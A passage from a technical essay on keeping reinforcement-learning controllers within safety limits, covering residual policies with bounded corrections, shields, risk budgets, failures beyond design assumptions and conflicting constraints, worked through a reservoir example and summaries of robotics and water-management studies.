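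The method comes from robotics, and its early versions had no such bound. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl et al., 2018), a robot arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-designed controller steered the arm, and a learned policy added corrections for contact and friction. When the standing blocks were out of line, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the corrections and in 2 of 20 without them. But the stability argument for the hand-designed controller holds only if one ignores the corrections. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen et al., 2018) sets the network's last layer to zero at the start of training, so the robot at first does exactly what the base controller would do, though later corrections can still be harmful.

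### How large a correction the base controller can absorb

To guarantee a hard limit, the designer treats the correction as one more disturbance and checks that the base controller can cope with the worst one. Let $V$ be a control invariant set, and let "low" and "high" now be the ends of the safe action set for a given state and inflow. The condition is

$$\text{low} + \Delta \;\le\; b(s, q) \;\le\; \text{high} - \Delta$$

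for every state in $V$ and every inflow the model allows. Any correction up to $\Delta$ then gives a safe release, so the limits hold for any network, as they do with a shield.

The gate controller from the reference governor example can serve as the base controller, with its storage target fixed at 63, midway between the drought threshold of 46 and the flood threshold of 80:

$$b = q + 0.2\,(s - 63)$$

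Let $x = s - 63$ be the gap between storage and the target. The water balance becomes $x_{\text{next}} = 0.8x - \delta$. If the gap is at most $5\Delta$ today, it is at most $4\Delta + \Delta = 5\Delta$ tomorrow. Keeping storage between 46 and 80 therefore allows a $\Delta$ of up to 3.4.

The limits on the release are stricter. The release can differ from the inflow by up to $2\Delta$, with $\Delta$ from the gap and $\Delta$ from the correction. If the inflow is always between 3 and 6, the release stays between 1 and 8 only if $3 - 2\Delta \ge 1$ and $6 + 2\Delta \le 8$, so $\Delta$ can be at most 1. Storage then stays between 58 and 68, provided it starts there. If the inflow could be anywhere from 1 to 8, $\Delta$ would have to be zero.

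A drought needs a different base controller, such as one that always releases 1. If the policy may add up to $\Delta$ a day, the reservoir loses up to $0.6 + \Delta$ a day, and a 60-day drought requires a starting storage of

$$10 + 60\,(0.6 + \Delta)$$

Starting at 58 leaves room for corrections of up to 0.2 a day. Allowing 0.4 a day would require 70.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, derive a bound that changes with the state. Their base controller moves a robot arm along a path, estimates outside forces and cancels them, and the policy adds torque to cancel whatever the estimate misses. They measure the arm's error by the cost the base controller minimises when it plans. If $\lVert x \rVert$ is the size of the tracking error, the base controller lowers this cost by at least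 $c\lVert x \rVert^2$ per step, and an uncancelled disturbance raises it by at most $\gamma$ times its size. To keep the cost from rising whenever the error exceeds a chosen radius $r$, the correction can be at most

$$\rho = \frac{c}{\gamma}\,\big(\lVert x \rVert^2 - r^2\big)$$

and must be zero inside the radius. The bound is larger when the arm is far off its path because the base controller then pulls it back harder.

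With the constants Kim and colleagues estimate and a radius of 0.05, an error of 0.1 allows a correction of only about 0.04 newton-metres, but the disturbances to cancel are on the scale of newton-metres. The team therefore multiplies the bound by 3.5 and caps it at 3 newton-metres, which by their formula widens the guaranteed radius to 0.79. They also estimate $c$ and $\gamma$ from the 10th and 90th percentiles of simulated data, so the guarantee may not cover the worst states.

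A simulated test replaced the policy with one that pushed as hard as possible in the same direction as the disturbance. The error stayed within the theoretical limit with the bound and grew strongly without it. On a real arm, the trained policy reduced the tracking error by 27.8% on a circular path and 16.7% on a figure of eight.

### A pumped-storage plant

Pumped-storage plants store energy by pumping water uphill. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Park and Kim, 2026) simulates a plant whose pump can change speed. The plant commits to an average power consumption for each five-minute block, and electricity markets typically penalise deviations from it. In the model, the pump's most efficient speed falls from 53 hertz at 30 megawatts to 47 hertz at 70 megawatts, so a pump that always runs at 50 hertz is usually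 inefficient, which also wears it out faster.

The base controller adjusts a gate that regulates the flow of water. It sets the opening from the power demanded, then corrects it using the present and accumulated errors. It contains nothing learned, which makes it easier to audit. The policy leaves the gate alone and changes only the speed:

$$\omega = 50 + 4u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1$$

The speed command therefore stays between 46 and 54 hertz. The policy's reward penalises missed power targets and a wear index that combines power changes, gate movements and lost efficiency.

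Kwon and colleagues call the worst case certifiable by construction, because the gate controller secures the commitment and can always absorb the permitted changes in speed. The formula guarantees the range of speed commands, but the gate's ability to absorb them is a design assumption, and the paper does not prove a limit on the error in a block's average power. The plant model supports the assumption for steady operation. At 70 megawatts, the gate needs an opening of about 0.71 at 46 hertz and 0.88 at 54 hertz, where 1 is fully open. But the gate can move by only 0.004 a second, so moving between these openings takes about 40 seconds. If the policy changed the speed that much near the end of a block, the gate might not have time to compensate.

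The tests simulated an hour of operation with ten random seeds. Demand changed by up to 8 megawatts between blocks in the normal scenario and by up to 15 in the stress scenario. The tracking error is the average absolute difference between promised and actual block power, in megawatts.

| Controller | Normal: tracking error | Normal: wear index | Stress: tracking error | Stress: wear index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
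| Base controller at fixed speed | 0.191 | 0.0134 | 1.164 | 0.0156 |
| Model predictive control | 0.616 | 0.0060 | 1.295 | 0.0120 |
| Residual policy, tracking only | 0.218 | 0.0157 | 0.290 | 0.0188 |
| Residual policy, tracking and wear | 0.300 | 0.0036 | 1.179 | 0.0068 |

Compared with the base controller alone, the policy trained on both goals lowered the wear index by 73% in the normal scenario and 56% under stress, but raised the tracking error by 57% and 1% respectively. Model predictive control did worse on both measures, even though it was given the plant's equations and the wear index. However, its prediction horizon was only 45 seconds, a small part of a five-minute block.

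The size of the wear saving is uncertain. In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues made the efficiency penalties up to 30% milder or harsher and found savings of about 20% in the normal scenario and 40–49% under stress. That range of penalties includes the unchanged model, but the main results for that model are savings of 73% and 56%. The wear index is also a calculated proxy, and an average tracking error can hide a single badly missed block.

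Under stress, the base controller missed its commitment by more than a megawatt on average, and the policy that could change only the speed did no better. The tracking-only policy, which could also move the gate by up to 5% of its range, cut the error by 75%. (The paper's text gives this policy's error as 0.215, but the results table gives 0.290.) Keeping the policy away from the gate protects a good base controller but also prevents the policy from correcting a poor one.

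### Staying close to a trusted policy's record

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) limits the accumulated risk from the learned policy instead of the size of each correction. The controller runs the pumps that fill rooftop water tanks. A learned policy can reduce costs and carbon emissions by pumping when electricity is cheap and clean. But the tanks also hold water for fighting fires, so they should stay near a safe level of 40 cubic metres, half their capacity. A risk score adds up the squared distance from this level and the squared energy use in each hour.

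Alongside the real tank, a program simulates a second one run by a trusted policy with the same water demand. At every hour, the two risk totals must satisfy

$$R_{\text{real}} \le (1 + \lambda)\,R_{\text{trusted}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, for example, the real total may be up to 40% higher.

Always mixing the two policies in the same proportions does not guarantee this, because a bad enough learned action can break the limit even with a small share. Checking the inequality each hour isn't enough either. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, the trusted total is 100 and the real total is 150, so the allowance is used up. If the simulated tank is at 40 and the real one at 30, the next hour adds nothing to the trusted total but 100 to the real one, whatever the pump does. (This ignores the energy term.)

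Yang and colleagues therefore hold part of the allowance in reserve. If the real pump copies the trusted one from now on, the difference $d$ between the two tanks stays the same. When the simulated tank is a distance $y$ from the safe level, the real tank's risk for that hour is at most

$$(y + d)^2 \le (1 + \lambda)\,y^2 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right)d^2$$

The first term on the right is within the allowance, so a reserve of $(1 + 1/\lambda)\,d^2$ for each remaining hour covers the rest. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a difference of $d = 2$ and ten hours left, the reserve is $3 \times 4 \times 10 = 120$. The controller accepts a learned action only if the allowance still covers the reserve afterwards. Otherwise it moves the action towards the trusted action, which always remains available.

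Yang and colleagues prove that the limit then holds at every hour, for any demand and any learned policy. They also bound the expected loss in performance from this protection, which grows with the distance between the learned and trusted actions and falls to zero when $\lambda$ is large enough.

The tests of the method used a year of data for 20 buildings. The table gives average costs and the highest risk ratio. The trusted policy's own ratio is above 1, so the ratio must be relative to some better benchmark.

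| Controller | Energy cost (US$) | Carbon (kg) | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 7,344 | 17,994 | 2.04 |
| Combined, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 6,872 | 17,037 | 2.76 |
| Combined, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 6,690 | 16,526 | 3.40 |
| Learning with a budget for expected risk | 6,584 | 16,820 | 4.60 |
| Learned policy alone | 6,169 | 16,123 | 6.17 |

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the combined controller spent 9% less on energy than the trusted policy and emitted 8% less carbon. When the researchers added large random errors to the demand data, the reductions were 11% and 7%. The highest risk ratio rose to 5.68, compared with 11 for the learned policy alone. The combined controller never broke the inequality in the tests, while both other learned controllers sometimes did.

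The inequality limits total risk, so it does not keep the water above any particular level. When the trusted policy's total risk is high, the learned policy is allowed more risk too. The proof does not support using the number of violations as the risk, which would otherwise give a hard limit because 1.8 times zero violations is still zero. It assumes a smooth risk that rises in every direction from a single best point, and a count of violations does not meet that assumption.

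### Compared with a shield

Yang and colleagues' method resembles a shield because it checks each action when the policy proposes it. In residual control with a fixed bound, the designer does all the checking in advance. At run time the controller only adds two numbers, so it doesn't have to run a solver that could fail or look up a set of safe states.

The drawback is that a fixed bound must be small enough for the worst state but applies in every state. With 63 in storage and an inflow of 4, the base controller releases 4 and the policy can change this to anything from 3 to 5, whereas a shield using the thresholds of 46 and 80 would allow any release from 1 to 8. Kim and colleagues compromise with a bound that varies with the state but takes only a short calculation.

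The policy can adjust the base controller's settings instead of its output. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) warns that this weakens any safety guarantee the base controller had. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) avoids the problem by restricting the policy to settings that all keep the system in the same safe set. In the reservoir example, the policy could choose the fraction of the gap to close each day. If storage starts within 5 of the target and inflow stays between 3 and 6, any fraction from 0 to 0.4 meets every limit, even if it changes daily. But when storage is exactly 63, every fraction gives the same release, so the policy has no influence.

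### The price of a small bound

A small correction may achieve little because the base controller offsets it. Suppose water is so valuable this month that the policy adds the full 1 to every release. Storage falls, the base controller responds by releasing less, and storage levels off at 58, where the total release equals the inflow again. Starting from 63, the policy can deliver only 5 extra units of water, however long the high prices last. With a shield, it could deliver 17 by drawing storage down to 46.

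Experiments show the same problem. *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (2026) tested three bounds on the policy's corrections for a tiny robot that pushes a cell through moving fluid. Corrections limited to 5% of the robot's top speed were too weak to counteract the flow, and the robot often failed. A bound of 15% worked best, and 30% was less reliable, probably because the policy sometimes overcorrected.

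Liu, Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated electricity grids, where the base controller used an inaccurate model of the grid (*Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, 2024). They tried ten bounds on the policy's correction, the largest of which let it span as wide a range as the original action. Performance peaked at about 60% of the largest bound in two grids and 30% in the third. Smaller bounds kept the policy from reaching the best action, and larger ones made learning harder. To address this, they trained a second, smaller correction on top of the first. They chose the bounds to help learning, not to guarantee a limit. For a guarantee, the base controller would have to meet the limit even with both corrections added to its action.

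The exact bound matters less in some tasks. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) corrected robot policies trained on demonstrations. In a chair-pushing task, bounds from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to similar success rates, although training took longer with some of them. Very small corrections can be hard to learn. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that designers often scale corrections by about 0.1, so the base action dominates and the critic struggles to tell good corrections from bad ones.

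A designer who needs a guarantee can't choose the bound for performance alone. If the base controller can tolerate a correction of at most 1 but good performance requires 3, the designer needs either a better base controller or a shield that allows larger corrections when the state is safe enough.

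## Droughts, floods and faulty readings beyond the design assumptions

The shield's storage thresholds of 46 and 80 and the bounds on a learned correction depend on the same assumptions about the example reservoir: a drought brings at least 0.4 a day and lasts at most 60 days, a flood brings at most 12 a day for five days, and the gauges and outlets work as designed. Eventually, the weather or the equipment will violate one of these assumptions.

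A controller can fail in three ways. The policy may receive *unfamiliar inputs* and propose bad releases, even though the reservoir still behaves as the designer assumed. The *disturbance may exceed its bound*, as in a drought drier than the designer planned for. Or the *plant may no longer match the model*, for example because silt has blocked part of an outlet or a gauge has drifted. These failures can coincide, since a record flood is usually both new to the policy and larger than the bound, but they need different remedies. For example, more varied training can improve a policy's response to unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot make up for a lack of water in the reservoir.

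### The same events for every method

To separate the failures, take a policy that gets everything backwards. In dry weather it orders the maximum release of 8, and in a flood it orders the minimum of 1. A network could do this outside its training range, like the radial-basis policy that closed the gates as the flood grew. The policy faces five events:

- **Design drought:** storage starts at 46 and inflow is 0.4.
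- **Drier drought:** storage starts at 46 and inflow is 0.2.
- **Design flood:** storage starts at 80 and inflow is 12.
- **Larger flood:** storage starts at 80 and inflow is 14.
- **Faulty gauge:** the gauge reads 50 but storage is 40, and the design drought begins.

Dead storage lies below the outlets, so when an order exceeds the available water, only the available water is released. If the shield finds no safe release, it defaults to releasing 1 in a drought and 8 in a flood. The trusted base controller releases the same amounts, and the policy can change them by up to 0.2. To leave room for these corrections, the base controller needs to start droughts at a storage of 58 instead of 46, and floods at 79 instead of 80. With the faulty gauge, it starts at a reading of 58, when the true storage is 48.

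| Method | Event | First violated limit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs or constrained training alone | Design drought | Minimum release, day 6 | Bad policy |
| | Design flood | Capacity, day 2 | Bad policy |
| Output layer for today's limits | Design drought | Minimum release, day 6 | Bad policy, no check on later days |
| | Design flood | Capacity, day 3 | Bad policy, no check on later days |
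| Shield | Design drought or flood | None | |
| | Drier drought | Minimum release, day 46 | Inflow below the bound |
| | Larger flood | Capacity, day 4 | Inflow above the bound |
| | Faulty gauge | Minimum release, day 44 | Plant differs from the model |
| Base controller with small corrections | Design drought or flood | None | |
| | Drier drought | Minimum release, day 49 | Inflow below the bound |
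| | Larger flood | Capacity, day 4 | Inflow above the bound |
| | Faulty gauge | Minimum release, day 48 | Plant differs from the model |

Without a check on its output, the policy empties the reservoir in five days, and on the sixth the river gets only the inflow. The output layer doesn't help in this drought, but in the flood it delays the violation by one day by raising the second day's release from 1 to 3. With either method, the drier drought and the larger flood cause violations on the same days as the design events, because the policy empties or fills the reservoir before the extra severity has much effect.

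The output layer works better against a policy that releases too little water. If the policy ordered no release in the design drought, the layer would raise every order to 1 and the water would last the full 60 days. An output bound therefore protects the present day whatever the policy orders, while a shield or a suitable base controller also protects later days if the design assumptions hold.

When the inflow is outside its bound, no method can enforce the limit, because correcting the policy's actions doesn't add water or storage capacity. From a storage of 46, an inflow of 0.2 supports the minimum release for only 45 days, even under a perfect policy. In the larger flood, storage rises by at least 6 a day and passes 100 on the fourth day.

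The shield can still warn of a violation in advance. On the first day of the drier drought, releasing 1 would leave 45.2 in storage, below the next day's threshold of 45.4. No release is safe, so the shield can raise an alarm 45 days before the river runs short. In the larger flood, the alarm also comes on the first day, three days before the reservoir overtops. Starting a drought with more water than the threshold requires delays the violation. With 58 in storage at the start, the reservoir could supply the minimum release for all 60 days of the drier drought.

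A small departure from the design assumptions also does less damage than a large one. If inflow is 0.39 instead of 0.4, the river is short by a total of 0.6 over the 60 days, all of it on the last day. At 0.2, the total shortfall is 12, spread over 15 days. Control theorists call the general property *input-to-state safety*. As *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) explains, the system stays inside an enlarged safe set, which grows with the disturbance. A designer can use this to bound how bad a violation can get, but states in the enlarged part may still break the legal limit.

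### When the gauge or the outlets are wrong

With 40 in storage, the reservoir can supply the minimum release for 50 days of the design drought. But the gauge reads 50, so the shield allows a release of 5 on the first day. If the policy releases that much, the river runs short on day 44. Even if the policy releases only the minimum, the available water is gone after 50 days. The gauge then reads 20, so the shield still allows a release of 5, although only that day's inflow of 0.4 is available.

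*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the same problem for cars that find their lane with a neural network. A controller may have a control invariant set proven for perfect readings, but the proof no longer applies if fog makes the network misplace the lane. A shield does not help if it gets its readings from the same network.

A simple program can find some of these faults by comparing each morning's measured storage with the value the water balance predicts from the previous day. Suppose silt has reduced the outlets' capacity from 8 to 6. On the first day of the design flood, the program predicts a storage of 84 but the gauge reads 86, so the program can raise an alarm that day. Without a response, the reservoir overtops on day four, as it does in the larger flood.

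The same check misses a constant error in the storage gauge. With an inflow of 0.4 and a release of 1, true storage falls from 40 to 39.4 and the reading falls from 50 to 49.4. Both fall by 0.6, which matches the water balance. The operator needs a second, independent gauge or a survey of the lake to find this error.

If the designer knows that the gauge is never off by more than 10, the shield can require a reading of at least 56 and at most 70, which keeps true storage between 46 and 80. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) develops a probabilistic version that estimates a range of possible sensing errors from data. If the true error pattern lies in that range, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with a probability of at least

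$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability that an action the shield allows would also pass with perfect sensing, and $\gamma$ is the probability that such an action keeps the system in the safe set for one step. If their product is 0.999, the probability of staying safe throughout a 60-day drought is at least 94%. The range may not contain the true error pattern, so the full guarantee also includes the probability that the data produced a range that does.

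A program can monitor the written assumptions too. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. The original shield assumes high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the monitor detects the broken assumption and builds a new shield from a repaired set of rules. A reservoir's monitor could similarly report any day with an inflow below 0.4 or above 12.

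### Experiments with changed systems

The effect of an outdated shield is easiest to see in Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*. They simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield keeps the vehicle's distance from each obstacle above its braking distance,

$$\frac{m v^2}{2F_b}$$

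where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ the maximum braking force. With a mass of 1, a speed of 2 and a braking force of 2, this distance is 1. If worn brakes halve the force, the vehicle needs a distance of 2, but the old shield still lets it come within 1.

Five policies learned to control a vehicle with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. Each policy was then tested for 100 episodes per setting, with masses from 0.4 to 1.6 and braking forces from 0.5 to 3.5. When the shield still used the original values, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Putting the correct values into the shield eliminated collisions at every setting without changing the policies. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the policies improved their performance when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but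 made little difference in most other cases.

The update used the simulator's true values, so the experiment does not show how to detect worn brakes. The simulation also had no random disturbances. Still, the same repair works for the reservoir if the operator knows that the outlets can carry only 6. The designer can then lower the flood threshold from 80 to 70, which leaves just enough room for the design flood.

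Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tackled the harder case in which nobody tells the shield what has changed. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that it learned in advance:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_i b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

The program recalculates the weights $b_i$ from recent observations but keeps the functions $g_i$ fixed. For example, if the reservoir's outlets deliver only 6 of every 8 units ordered, a weight on the ordered release could fall from 1 to 0.75.

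The shield also uses *conformal prediction* to set a margin for errors in these predictions. This method ranks past errors and picks one large enough to cover a chosen share of them. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the standard method picks the 99th smallest. An adaptive version adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. The shield then samples several actions from the policy and picks at random from the safest of those that pass the check. If none passes, it takes the action it predicts to be safest.

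The long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions and $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps on which no safe action exists. With 2% and 10%, the bound is 11.8%. Even if a safe action always exists, 2% of days is about seven days a year, so this is a soft limit.

The experiments used two simulated robots and four tasks. During training, the simulator multiplied gravity, friction, mass and two other properties by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and added extra hazards to three of the tasks. Each method had three training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, came close to the best combination of high reward and few violations on all four tasks.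 The six comparison algorithms received the true factors, whereas the shield had to infer the changes.

In a separate comparison that sampled ten actions at a time, the combined method still broke a limit on 0.65% to 2.29% of steps. It did so less often than the underlying algorithm without the shield on four of the eight robot and task combinations, and more often on the other four. Constrained training alone also performed poorly when the physics changed. For one robot, the total violation cost of the existing algorithms during training rose from 18.0 to 38.4 when the properties varied between episodes, even though each algorithm was given the size of every change. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users rely on the guarantee where the training data poorly cover extreme conditions.

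A third approach predicts failure directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains five networks to estimate the chance that a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. The shield uses the lowest estimates and changes the policy's action when the predicted safety falls too fast. It allows larger violations of this condition when the networks disagree more, so it also enforces a soft limit.

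The robot was trained on flat ground and tested on flat and uneven ground, with either large random errors in its actions or pushes twice as strong as in training. Without a shield, the policy's success rate fell sharply even when action errors were infrequent. The new shield kept the robot upright more often than a learned barrier function did, and the difference was largest under frequent disturbances.

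The networks' predictions were less reliable on unfamiliar, uneven ground. In the tests with pushes, they wrongly classed 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground, based on the last five steps of each episode. The average warning before a fall also shortened, from 30 steps (0.6 seconds) to 25 (0.5 seconds). A prediction horizon of 25 steps worked best overall, while 50 steps made the networks harder to train and the shield too cautious.

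Another version predicted the next state with the simulator's standard model, which did not include the changes in the test. At one point, this version's safety estimate dropped to about 0.5 while the true value stayed near 1, and the shield made corrections that the robot did not need. An error in the other direction could hide a coming fall. The version that learned the effects of actions from data did better under pushes and on new terrain, but worse when large action errors were frequent.

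### From robots to reservoirs

These experiments support two conclusions for water systems. A shield with outdated parameters can fail however good the policy is, and correcting the parameters can restore safety without retraining. Both conclusions also follow from the reservoir's arithmetic. The success rates and warning times do not apply to a reservoir, because it works on a different time scale and its greatest uncertainty is the weather.

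If a reservoir's shield looked only 25 daily steps ahead, for example, it would require just 25 in storage in the design drought. The policy could draw the reservoir down from 46 to 25 in three days, and the river would run short on day 29. The adaptive shield has a similar problem because it collects prediction errors for the first 100 steps of each episode before it applies its safety margin. That is a tenth of the robots' 1,000-step episodes, but a daily reservoir controller would take 100 days, which is longer than the whole design drought.

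A simulated robot can fall thousands of times in training, while a river's record may contain only two or three severe droughts. *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross‐Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting* (2020) notes that reservoir policies tend to overfit to the particular sequence of floods and droughts in their training data. Salaorni and colleagues add that good multi-year data may be hard to get for reservoirs other than Lake Como.

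*Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a study can miss this problem. It simulates the 14 sea gates of Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark, where the water level should stay between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference height. The program relearns its policy whenever a new weather forecast arrives, with a large penalty for leaving this range. In three scenarios of three days each, the learned controllers always kept the water level in range. A controller based on the operators' guidelines kept it in range 63% to 82% of the time, although in the normal scenario the level was never more than about a millimetre outside.

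Each learned controller trained on the same three days used in its test, with only small random changes to sea level and wind. The model uses average monthly inflow from streams and leaves out extreme rain and rapid snowmelt. In the model, a normal January inflow raises the fjord by about 2.6 centimetres a day when the gates are closed. Five times that inflow would fill the entire safe range in two days. The model also treats the water surface as flat, but strong wind can make level readings differ by 70 centimetres, nearly three times the width of the safe range. Kristjansen and colleagues plan to add a shield, but it would need a better model of both inflow and wind to be reliable in a storm.

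Studies of Californian reservoirs test policies against larger floods more directly. *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies* (Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) describes policies that use forecasts to release water from 14 reservoirs before floods. Tests on years left out of training showed that the training data had to include large floods to prevent overfitting.

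In a later study of Oroville, one of the 14 reservoirs, Taylor et al. scaled up floods to sizes expected once in 100, 200 and 300 years. They found that leaving the largest historical flood out of training did not harm one type of forecast-based policy, as long as one weight in the training objective was low enough. Policies trained on many artificial forecasts also handled forecast errors best. These policies have only a few adjustable parameters, so the results may not hold for a large neural network.

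### The cost of a wider bound

The obvious response to the drier drought and the larger flood is to assume worse weather from the start. For a drought of $N$ days with inflow $q_{\min}$ and a flood of $M$ days with inflow $q_{\max}$, storage on ordinary days must lie between

$$10 + N(1 - q_{\min}) \quad\text{and}\quad 100 - M(q_{\max} - 8)$$

With $N = 60$ and $M = 5$, wider bounds quickly shrink this range:

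| Lowest drought inflow | Highest flood inflow | Storage on ordinary days | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 46 to 80 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58 to 80 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 46 to 70 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 58 to 70 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 58 to 60 | 2 |

The wider bound limits how much water the operator can deliver every year, including years in which nothing extreme happens. With a drought threshold of 58, for example, a shielded policy can deliver only 5 extra units from a storage of 63, instead of 17. The other 12 units must stay in the reservoir in case inflow drops to 0.2 for 60 days.

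Preparing for a larger flood also weakens the protection against drought. At an inflow of 0.4, lowering the flood threshold from 80 to 70 cuts the longest drought the reservoir can cover from 116 days to 100. Stolz and colleagues make a similar point about vehicles. A shield can allow for uncertainty in the model, but the bounds must be tight to avoid excessive caution. Tight bounds cannot cover large changes to the system, so Stolz and colleagues update the shield instead.

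More data can narrow a bound. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shielded policies recovered much of their lost reward as the number of samples grew. But data on rare floods accumulate slowly, and a changing climate can make old records misleading.

Forecasts can let the operator act before a flood arrives. If the operator of the example reservoir always had two days' warning, the release could rise to 8 for those two days. With an inflow of 4, this would lower storage by 8, so the reservoir could hold 88 on ordinary days instead of 80. But the safety assumptions would then include the two-day warning. If the warning came only one day ahead, storage would be 84 when the flood began, and the reservoir would overtop on the fifth day.

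Across the 14 Californian reservoirs, forecast-based policies raised storage by an average of 8.1% of capacity and reduced the number of very large releases. For floods smaller than the 300-year event at Oroville, nearly all of these policies needed much less empty space than the current rules do, according to CW3E, a weather and water research centre at the University of California San Diego. With perfect forecasts, the reservoir would need almost no empty space for a flood of any size tested. But real forecasts are less dependable. At the start of February 2017, they underestimated Oroville's coming peak inflow, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that the operator would have needed some empty space as well as the forecasts.

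A designer also has to add together the margins for different failures. Suppose the example reservoir's shield must cover a drought inflow of 0.2, a flood inflow of 14 and a gauge that can be off by 10 in either direction. The reading would have to be at least 68 for the drought and at most 60 for the flood. No reading meets both, so the designer would have to install a better gauge, enlarge the outlets or accept less protection against one of the two events.

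## When no action can meet every limit

With 10.3 units in storage and an inflow of 0.2, the example reservoir has only 0.5 available above dead storage, but the law requires a release of 1. Until now, the outlets could not reach the last 10 units. Suppose that the dam also has a low valve that can drain them. Keeping those units in the lake, perhaps to protect its fish, is then a rule that the controller can break, so it must choose which of the two rules to violate.

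### What the software does

Many programs never check whether the permitted interval is empty. A program that clips a proposal $u$ to a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 0.5 can apply the two bounds in either order:

$$\min\big(0.5,\; \max(1, u)\big) = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \max\big(1,\; \min(0.5, u)\big) = 1$$

When the bounds conflict, the one applied last determines the release, whatever the policy proposed. If the inflow stays at 0.2, applying the maximum last gives the river 0.5 on the first day and 0.2 a day after that, and storage stays at 10. With the opposite order, the river gets its full 1 for 12 days, but by then the lake holds only 0.7. The clip function in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, applies the maximum last and gives no warning, so a programmer who uses it gives the lake priority over the river, perhaps without noticing.

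The other methods in earlier sections behave just as differently on the same day:

| Component | Release |
|---|---|
| Clipping, maximum last | 0.5 |
| Clipping, minimum last | 1 |
| Sigmoid layer, raw output of 0 | 0.75 |
| HardNet layer, proposal of 3 | 0.5 |
| HardNet layer, proposal of 0 | 1 |
| Masking | None (division by zero) |
| Solver for the closest permitted release | None (error) |

When no release meets every limit, the HardNet formula turns a large proposed release into a small one and a small one into a large one. Masking rules out every release, so the remaining probabilities add to zero. A solver at least reports that the problem has no solution, but the surrounding program decides what happens next. It might crash, repeat yesterday's release or send the solver's last intermediate result to the gates.

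A shield can run out of safe actions long before the feasible set is empty, as it did in the drier drought of the previous section. The designer can use the time in between if the program treats an empty safe action set as a warning instead of crashing.

### Ranking the limits

One solution is to rank the limits and satisfy them in order. Let $v_1(a)$ be the amount by which a release $a$ breaks the most important limit, and $v_2(a)$ the amount by which it breaks the next. The program solves

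$$v_1^* = \min_a v_1(a), \qquad\text{then}\qquad v_2^* = \min_a v_2(a) \;\text{ subject to }\; v_1(a) \le v_1^*$$

and continues down the list. From the actions that remain, it picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

If the outlets' capacity ranks first, then the river, then dead storage, the first step leaves releases from 0 to 8 and the second leaves 1 to 8. The third step narrows this to 1, which takes 0.5 from dead storage. If dead storage ranks above the river, the release is 0.5. Clipping gave the same two releases, but the specification now states the order, so the river authority can read it and object. The method also works for several dams at once.

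The highest-ranked limit still holds whenever any action can meet it, and the controller breaks a lower limit only as far as the limits above it require. But the ranking doesn't reflect how much is lost when each limit is broken. If dead storage ranks highest, the river gets nothing on a day without inflow once the lake is down to 10 units. Splitting a limit in two can help. The designer could rank a survival flow of 0.3 above dead storage and the rest of the legal minimum below it. At an inflow of 0.2, the lake would then lose 0.1 a day, so its last 10 units would maintain the survival flow for 100 days.

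### Slack with a penalty

Another solution lets the program break a limit at a price. It adds a *slack variable* to each limit, which measures the violation, and penalises the slack:

$$\min_{a,\,\xi_r,\,\xi_d}\; (a-u)^2 + \rho_r\,\xi_r + \rho_d\,\xi_d$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad a \ge 1 - \xi_r, \qquad a \le s - 10 + q + \xi_d, \qquad 0 \le a \le 8, \qquad \xi_r, \xi_d \ge 0$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the river's shortfall, $\xi_d$ is the water taken from dead storage, and $\rho_r$ and $\rho_d$ are the penalty weights. The problem always has a solution, because enough slack makes any release between 0 and 8 allowed.

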